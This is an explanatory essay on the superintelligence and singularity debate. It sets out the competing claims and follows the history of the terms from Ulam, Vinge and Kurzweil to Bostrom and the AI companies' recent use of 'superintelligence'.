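# Is superintelligence achievable? The singularity debate and the change of vocabulary

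## What is being claimed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1950s, computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued over whether people could build one, and whether a machine smarter than its makers would improve itself at a runaway pace. That event was long called "the singularity", but most researchers, companies and officials now speak of superintelligence instead. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books, as they no longer do. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes human-level AI as having moved within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

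People on both sides often defend one claim with evidence for another, so the terms need some care. For instance, a chart of rising AI test scores is relevant to how soon capable machines will arrive, but hardly relevant to whether they would set off a runaway increase in intelligence.

### Human-level machines and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Writers disagree about which humans it must match. Chalmers uses the average person as the standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines "weak" AGI as performing general tasks at about the average human level, and "full" AGI as handling roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or better, without help. These standards are far apart because the average person has little expertise outside their own job. People can therefore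 agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book, as quoted in the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) names domains such as scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

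Chalmers suggests that "greatly" should mean a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. He calls a lower stage "AI+", for a machine that is merely more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent when it is more capable than large organisations of people. That is a higher standard than beating the best individual at everything, because organisations can divide up work that no member could do alone. They add that even such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be sure it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

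Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a program that far surpasses humans only at chess does not meet it. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. After less than a day of training it decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning chess program, and according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) it would easily beat the whole of humanity playing as one team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, cites a gap in Elo rating (the points system that ranks players by their results) that gives a game program an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history.

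AlphaZero is superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it cannot write a letter or read an X-ray. A pocket calculator is likewise superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody calls it a superintelligence. AlphaZero learned each game through millions of practice games, without applying what it had learned from one to another. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that its predecessor AlphaGo, which mastered Go, could not carry its skill over even to similar games.

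Today's debate centres on far less narrow systems, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well across a vast amount of internet writing. They then train it on demonstrations by experts. Finally, they have it attempt problems, above all in mathematics and coding, and learn from whether its attempts succeed. Training compute, the amount of calculation this takes, has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade for the largest runs, according to Genewein and colleagues.

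### Machines that build better machines

Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that is good at intellectual work in general should be good at it too. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. The "self" is slightly misleading, because no single program has to rewrite its own code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in terms of a workforce. AI systems that can do research in effect add to the number of researchers. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

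The loop can run through hardware (better chips, and more of them) or software (better algorithms, data and code). Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

RSI comes in degrees, and the mild degrees are too ordinary to call an explosion. Engineers have long designed better computer chips with tools that run on existing chips. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already improve their successors by creating or selecting training data for them.

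An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement (RSI) that speeds up with each round and carries machines far beyond human ability. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Current writers set the threshold differently. Chan and colleagues call it an explosion when AI progress that would otherwise take years happens in months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as a process in which each generation of AI builds the next faster and better than it was built itself, so that capabilities grow exponentially.

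"Exponentially" alone is a weak test, though. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that something growing at 2 percent a year is growing exponentially but would take almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger. Most writers who expect an explosion have something faster in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

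Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. He does not count greater speed as greater intelligence, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than yours might only have the same ideas sooner. Either explosion could happen without the other, although he thinks the two would work particularly well together.

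The word "singularity" has a loose sense, in which technological change becomes ever more rapid and its consequences unpredictable, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses it in an intermediate sense, to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people and so transform human history.

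Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into separate claims. The hypothesis requires that the general intelligence of artificial agents is a quantity that grows, and that its growth accelerates and keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude. It also requires that this growth causes a break in human history, after which humanity's fate depends on the machines. Any of these claims could be false while the others were true. Intelligence might not be a quantity. If it is, it might grow rapidly for a few years and then level off, as many fast-growing quantities do. Machines could also conceivably become enormously intelligent while people still run the world.

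### Four separate claims

The debate runs together at least four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible in principle.
2. People can build it.
3. It would come by a runaway process, that is, an intelligence explosion.
4. It is near.

Claim 1 is about what is physically possible. Someone can accept it and still doubt claim 2, much as they can accept that the laws of physics allow a crewed voyage to another star but doubt that any crew will ever arrive. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, came close to this position when he suggested that the brain might be too complex for people to emulate soon. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had allowed centuries for emulating it.

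Claim 2 is also weaker than a prediction, because it concerns what people are able to do, and they may not do it. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the work. A campaigner who wants a treaty against superintelligence, and expects to get it, can consistently hold claim 2, since the treaty would have little point if people could not build superintelligence.

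Claim 2 does not depend on claim 3. Suppose human engineers make their best machine slightly more capable every year, at a constant pace and with no help from earlier machines. If nothing stops them, their machine will eventually match the best human minds and, after enough years, far surpass them, without any explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and only one of them is recursive improvement. The others are scaling up existing kinds of system, discovering new kinds, and having large collectives of AI agents achieve together what none could alone. More than one of these could happen at the same time.

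Claim 3 combines two ideas, self-improvement and suddenness, and it is also possible to accept one without the other. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives an example of each position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent years arguing that a machine would improve itself abruptly, now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement gets going. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects it to build gradually.

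The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a route that needs no intelligent machines. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing, and he argued that these trends, if they continued, would eventually raise intelligence to any level. Chalmers did not dispute that this could happen without an intelligence explosion, but he objected that it would take too long. He replied that 300 years of rising IQ scores would add 90 points, which might take people past today's cleverest human but is far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

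One can also accept claim 3 without claim 4, expecting a runaway but not soon. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent and might be decades or centuries away. He also described a scenario in which a machine that had reached the right level would rewrite itself into a radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. Chalmers, whose "before long" means "within centuries", said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

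The reverse combination exists too. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses "ASI pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) for people who believe AI will do approximately everything better than they can within their natural lifetimes. That is claim 4 if "near" is read generously, and it leaves open whether machines or human engineers will make the improvements.

Some of the claims depend on others. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is near must also think that people can build it, and therefore that it is possible. Claim 3, unlike the others, is conditional, so one can believe that human-level machines would set off a runaway and still doubt that anybody will ever build such a machine.

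### Who holds what

Chalmers sorted the 26 articles written in response to his own and counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical. This count doesn't show what each sceptic doubted. Four positions recur in the literature, and the disagreements between them concern different claims.

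Good and Chalmers both hold that human-level machines would lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, though they disagreed on dates. Good expected superintelligence by 2000. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that machines cannot match the mind. Penrose, at least, means computers. He allows that the brain is a non-computational physical mechanism, which leaves room for an artificial one.

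Those who deny that intelligence is a single scale object more to that way of measuring it than to the idea of superhuman machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, calls AGI a flawed concept but still advocates machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has also questioned the idea of general intelligence. On this view, there is no single quantity that runaway improvement could multiply, so the table marks claim 3 as denied in the form Good gave it.

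The last position is that machines may become very capable without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants human-level AI for the sake of argument and considers an explosion unlikely, without calling it physically impossible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", also belong in this group.

| Position | Holders | 1. Possible in principle | 2. People can build it | 3. By a runaway | 4. Near |
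|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence follows from human-level machines | Good; Chalmers | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Leaves open |
| Machines cannot match the mind | Lucas; Penrose | Denies, for computers | Denies, for computers | Denies | Denies |
| Intelligence is not one scale | Goldfeder and colleagues; Prinz | Leaves open | Leaves open | Denies, in Good's form | Leaves open |
| Capable machines without a runaway | Thorstad; Narayanan and Kapoor | Leaves open | Leaves open | Denies | Leaves open |

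## How "singularity" came to mean the arrival of superhuman machines

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation stops giving a usable answer, usually because the quantity it describes grows towards infinity. For example, 1 divided by x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists found singularities in their models of black holes. In these models, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, all of the hole's mass collapses into an infinitesimal volume where gravity approaches infinity. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there.

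People who applied the word "singularity" to history used it in two senses. Some meant that a quantity, such as the speed of progress, would grow towards infinity. Others meant that existing ideas would stop working, so nobody could predict what came next.

### A conversation with von Neumann

The earliest use of "singularity" that later writers cite is one sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on early computers. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

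This is thin evidence of what von Neumann thought. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them had used the word. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had rushed his first draft to meet a deadline. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value and so has no limit, not even infinity. Both men would have known the term, but we can't tell from one sentence whether either of them meant it in that sense.

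The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines either, although the same memoir describes von Neumann's work on computing and his unfinished theory of automata. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

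The idea of a runaway driven by superhuman machines came from Good. His 1965 article argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, would set off an intelligence explosion. Good did not call this explosion a singularity. The word was already in print, but nobody had yet used it for his idea.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, said in a 2001 interview that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that if people ever built a machine as intelligent as themselves, things would very soon be different. People would no longer provide the creative impetus, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the interview in its *Singularity* entry.

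Vinge then wrote a short opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison relies on the impossibility of seeing into a black hole and doesn't involve anything becoming infinite.

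His immediate worry was about writing fiction. If superhuman minds were coming soon, a realistic story about an interstellar future was impossible, because no human author could say what such minds would do. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between, to set progress back enough that the world would still be intelligible.

Most later writers quote Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored that March. Vinge began by predicting that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He published a slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, which omits the black hole and instead has science-fiction writers come up against "an opaque wall across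 the future".

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do so.
- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought that improving people, which he called "intelligence amplification", was probably much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed several projects, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. He also thought the internet was badly underestimated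 as a tool that joins people and machines. So in 1993 the singularity still meant the arrival of superhuman minds of any kind, whether machines or improved people.

Vinge also distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which are different in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that much speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

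The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting results within thirty years for three decades. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He described some symptoms to watch for as it approached:

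- Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would finally come true.
- Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace.
- People in other creative fields would begin to share the science-fiction writers' difficulty in imagining the future.

The event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, as they adjusted a few settings on a model that had never done anything remarkable.

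Unusually for an enthusiast, Vinge also said what people should expect to see if he was wrong. His essay drew on a workshop held in August 1992, where most participants agreed that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. If they were right, or if philosophical critics of machine intelligence such as John Searle were, Vinge expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. People would have very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

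He was sure, however, that the singularity would happen if it could. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. His case that people will build superhuman machines if they can rests on competition alone.

### How much of the future is unknowable?

Some of Vinge's most sympathetic readers disliked the opaque wall. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) collected short comments on the idea, then opened two weeks of debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that hoped technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. He invited Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others.

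In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that all went by the name "singularity": that technological progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third turned out false, people would say there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom doubted the third claim. If the makers of the first superintelligences succeeded in giving them particular values, he argued, one could predict a good deal from those values. He added that if nothing about the outcome were knowable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it a good one.

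Hanson begged Vinge to disavow the idea of a wall beyond which nothing can be known. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it generally does, and he pointed out that Vinge admitted to enjoying thinking about what lay beyond the wall. Hanson's objection seems right, because Vinge's own essay discusses at length what strongly superhuman minds would be like, including how they might copy and merge parts of themselves. That discussion is difficult to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know anything about such minds.

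### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition does not mention superhuman machines, although Kurzweil expected them. It is closer to the conversation Ulam remembered than to anything Vinge wrote.

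Kurzweil's singularity also had a date, 2045. According to LessWrong, an internet forum with its own reference pages, people who reason this way point to exponential improvement in computer chips, internet speeds, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, and extend the curves to predict what engineers will be able to do. Vinge had used a hardware trend too, but only to estimate when superhuman intelligence would appear. He did not think the trend would be much use for predicting what happened after that.

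Others used the word for acceleration before Kurzweil. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog* in which the singularity comes when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. It also quotes a 1997 book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030. But the idea became associated with Kurzweil. In 2011 *The New Yorker* attributed "the Singularity" to him and explained it as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, which is much closer to Vinge's meaning than to the definition in Kurzweil's book.

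### Three schools

By then "the singularity" had several meanings, and Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate them on his research institute's blog. He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil; John Smart; Alvin Toffler (with a question mark) |
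| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that are smarter than people can use their intelligence to make minds that are smarter still | This feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good; Yudkowsky |

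He compared the strong form of the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction in uranium runs away when each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. Intelligence would likewise grow faster and faster if each improvement led, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone can easily believe all the core claims: that change is accelerating, that it will lead to smarter-than-human minds, that those minds will make the world very strange, and that they will be good at designing their successors.

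Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Using it to predict the computers of 2099 conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim if smarter-than-human machines appear well before then, because on that claim nobody can know what those machines will have done. The prediction also conflicts with a strong intelligence explosion. Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improved chips, and machines that think at the speed of transistors should improve them much faster. On this view, the computers predicted for 2099 would arrive much earlier.

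The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not say so. If we cannot predict what superhuman minds will do, we cannot predict that they will rapidly improve themselves until they approach physical limits.

The strong event-horizon claim is the hardest of the three to defend. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued that anyone who could predict its moves would have to play as well as it did. That is true of single moves, but a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it would beat them in a game.

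The schools are arguing about different things. Accelerating change is mostly an argument that superintelligence is near, and the intelligence explosion is the claim that it would arrive through a runaway process. The event horizon is a claim about what people could know afterwards, and it could be false even if all four claims that make up the wider debate were true.

Yudkowsky said that the event horizon was the original meaning of "singularity". Vinge's 1993 essay, however, contains ideas from all three schools: a hardware trend with dates, an intellectual runaway and an opaque wall. In the 2001 interview, he said that the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion share this premise.

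### The movement and the rapture

The word also gave a movement its name. In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept. It later came to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible and beneficial, and that its supporters work towards. Kurzweil used the term more loosely, for a person who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

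In the same year Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to speed up the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to build one that would be. The institute thus spent most of its time on how an intelligence explosion could go wrong. It also helped run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on science, technology and the future.

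Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Its stated purpose was to prepare leaders for the challenges of accelerating change, an idea associated with Kurzweil, while the Singularity Institute's work was based on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. A newspaper reader who saw both names would have had little reason to think they referred to different ideas.

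As early as 1994, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* mocked belief in the singularity as an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly about how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics. The joke that lasted comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, in which a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, at the end of the world, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books calls MacLeod's use of the phrase clearly dismissive and ironic.

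The phrase soon became "the rapture of the nerds", as the novelist Cory Doctorow quoted it in the science-fiction magazine Locus (2007). He thought it aptly described a "progressive apocalypse", in which there is so much progress that people run out of it. He took Vinge's singularity to mean the moment when people can copy their minds into software, although uploading is not one of Vinge's four routes. He and Charles Stross later used the phrase as the title of a comic novel. The science journalist John Horgan was more serious about the comparison with religion. In 2008 he wrote that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and that engineers ought to work on problems such as poverty and climate change. He introduced a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by comparing Yudkowsky's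 beliefs with those of a prominent geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

Writers on the singularity used religious language themselves, so the critics did not invent the resemblance. In 1998 Yudkowsky called the last stage of the process "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn", and wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. Vinge ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension. Broderick (2012) wondered about a coming state that was "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both". Parousia is the Second Coming of Christ.

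Kurzweil replied that his predictions came from data on the exponential growth of computing, and that his critics were making the common mistake of expecting change to continue in a straight line. Yudkowsky complained that "geek religion" was a fourth meaning of the word, one that people reinvent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. He wrote that these readers learn none of the three theses he found interesting.

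This seems a fair reply to Horgan. If people long for something, that is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong, and it doesn't affect whether a trend in computing speed exists. The religious comparison is a stronger objection to the "opaque wall", the claim that nobody can predict what follows the singularity. Anders Sandberg, a researcher sympathetic to the subject, had complained in the 1990s that people end discussions by declaring the world after the singularity unpredictable, much as a believer ends them with "It is the Will of God".

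By 2012 even the Singularity Institute's director, Muehlhauser, was keeping some distance from the word. Muehlhauser (2012) and a co-author argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that an intelligence explosion would then probably follow. They first explained what they were not claiming, because people associated "singularity" with several ideas they did not intend to defend.

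## Why people now say "superintelligence"

The word "superintelligence" is more than a century older than Ulam's sentence about a singularity, but for most of that time it had nothing to do with machines. Brigitte Nerlich (2024) traced its history in the *Oxford English Dictionary* for a University of Nottingham blog. The earliest quotation, from 1822, refers to God as "the Divine Superintelligence". By 1839 writers also used the word for spiritual insight beyond normal human understanding, and by about 1876 for great intellectual power of any kind.

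The first newspaper use that Nerlich found is in a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, about a newsman who controls world events with the help of a self-aware AI. By 1981, a newspaper writer was seriously discussing "creating superintelligence" as a decision that people would face decades or centuries later.

Bostrom gave the word a fixed definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. The word already appears in a draft by Bostrom (1997), which argues that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In *FAQ*, an answer posted online in August 1998, Bostrom (1998) allowed that a superintelligence might also run on a human brain with extra circuitry. So the word, like Vinge's "superhuman intelligence", did not yet refer only to machines. He also mentioned that people sometimes distinguished weak from strong superintelligence.

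### The Singularity Institute gives up its name

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first reason MIRI (2013) gave for the change was commercial. Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit from the institute the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

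The institute did some market research before choosing a new name. Researchers told it that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities change, so its name should be very general. Some supporters would worry that the new name gave little idea of the institute's work, and the staff replied that this was an advantage. Its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. When the new website opened, MIRI described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

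The immediate cause of the name change was therefore a conflict between brands, and the institute did not adopt "superintelligence" as a replacement. The researchers' comments are more revealing, because they gave the institute reason to think that in 2013 some people who might have worked on the problem did not want "singularity" on their CVs.

### Bostrom's book

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned readers that the book was not about technological acceleration, exponential growth or the other ideas grouped under "the singularity". He avoided the word because people had used it confusedly in many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopianism. (A millenarian movement expects a sudden and total transformation of the world, usually by God.) Most of these meanings had no bearing on his argument, so he thought he would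 be clearer without the word.

However, he kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that this possibility, and particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence, was the part of the singularity that interested him.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) found little that was conceptually new in Bostrom's book, and thought Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all its main ideas. He credited Bostrom with presenting them to the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world" in prose so careful that readers had to take them seriously. He suspected that the book had helped to alarm Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all recently warned about AI in public.

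The title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, did not catch on as a label immediately. *Singularity or transhumanism*, published in August 2014, discusses which word people should use for the future. Its eleven candidates include "cyborgism" and "robotopia" but not "superintelligence". *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of Bostrom's book in the magazine Pacific Standard, used the older word "singularity" in its headline.

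### The companies take it up

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two texts about superintelligence in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, chief executive Sam Altman and two co-founders described superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most powerful AI projects.

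Six weeks later, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control such systems. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-led that team, later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence with two partners. Fortune (2024) reported in June of that year that they had chosen the name to reflect the company's purpose. The company said at its launch that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. That September, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, though he said it could take longer.

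In June 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. People who opposed building superintelligence took up the word in the same year. In October the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in which Hinton, Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it.

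### How often people use the word

Nerlich also looked at how the frequency of the word has changed, using four sources that measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | What Nerlich found for "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| *Oxford English Dictionary* chart | Frequency in written English | Rare, with a gradual increase from 1920 to 2010, where the chart stops |
| Google Ngram Viewer | Frequency in digitised books | Flat until about 2014, then a sharp rise |
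| Nexis | Coverage in a news archive | A first rise around 2014, then a nearly vertical one around 2022 |
| Google Trends | Searches on Google | The biggest jump in 2020, when a film with the title *Superintelligence* came out |

The dates are consistent with Bostrom's book making the word known to people who read about AI, and ChatGPT then making it known to everyone else. Nerlich thought ChatGPT probably caused the second rise in the word's use in the news. But as the film shows, a jump in searches need not mean more interest in AI. Newspapers also published far more about AI of every kind after 2022, so the number of articles mentioning superintelligence could have grown even if journalists were no more likely than before to choose that word.

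A more serious limit is that Nerlich tracked only "superintelligence". Her curves are good evidence that the word became more common, but they can't show that it replaced "singularity". Counting uses of "singularity" wouldn't easily settle the question either, because mathematicians and physicists often use the word in other senses. What people in the field report about their own usage is better evidence of a decline. According to AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) no longer use "singularity" much. But that community is small and had particular reasons to avoid the word.

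### Five explanations

People have given some of the reasons for the change in their own words. Others are guesses, plausible to varying degrees.

**"Singularity" had several meanings.** In 1998, Bostrom pointed out that three separate claims went by that name, and in 2014 he gave this ambiguity as a reason for avoiding the word. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, an advocate suggests that the singularity could be the most important concept in human history, but concedes that the phrase has many definitions and easily causes confusion.

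**It had religious and futurist associations.** Bostrom documented this reason too, at least for himself. The New Yorker's profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, describes the transhumanists he had joined two decades earlier as a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" that expected the singularity. A philosopher who wanted academics and officials to listen had an obvious motive to sound different. But the new word did not end the religious comparisons. Pacific Standard's reviewer likened Bostrom's scenarios to disputes over whether the Rapture will come before or after the Great Tribulation. Nerlich wondered whether superintelligence was something people believe in rather than could recognise, which would return the word to its 1822 usage.

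The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the reasons it gave. Any effect on how other people talk is uncertain and was probably small. Singularity University kept its name, and the institute's new name doesn't contain the word "superintelligence", so the change is unlikely to have popularized that word.

"Superintelligence" names a thing without presupposing an intelligence explosion. I am inferring that this is why people now use the word, but it seems to me the most useful difference between it and "singularity".

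The word "superintelligence" names something people can build, inspect, sell or ban, which is harder to do with a turning point in history like the singularity. The 2023 proposal for an inspection agency and the 2025 call for a ban both need such an object, and people can support either one without believing in runaway self-improvement. But Bostrom did not give this as a reason for using the word, and could hardly have done so, since the runaway was the part that interested him.

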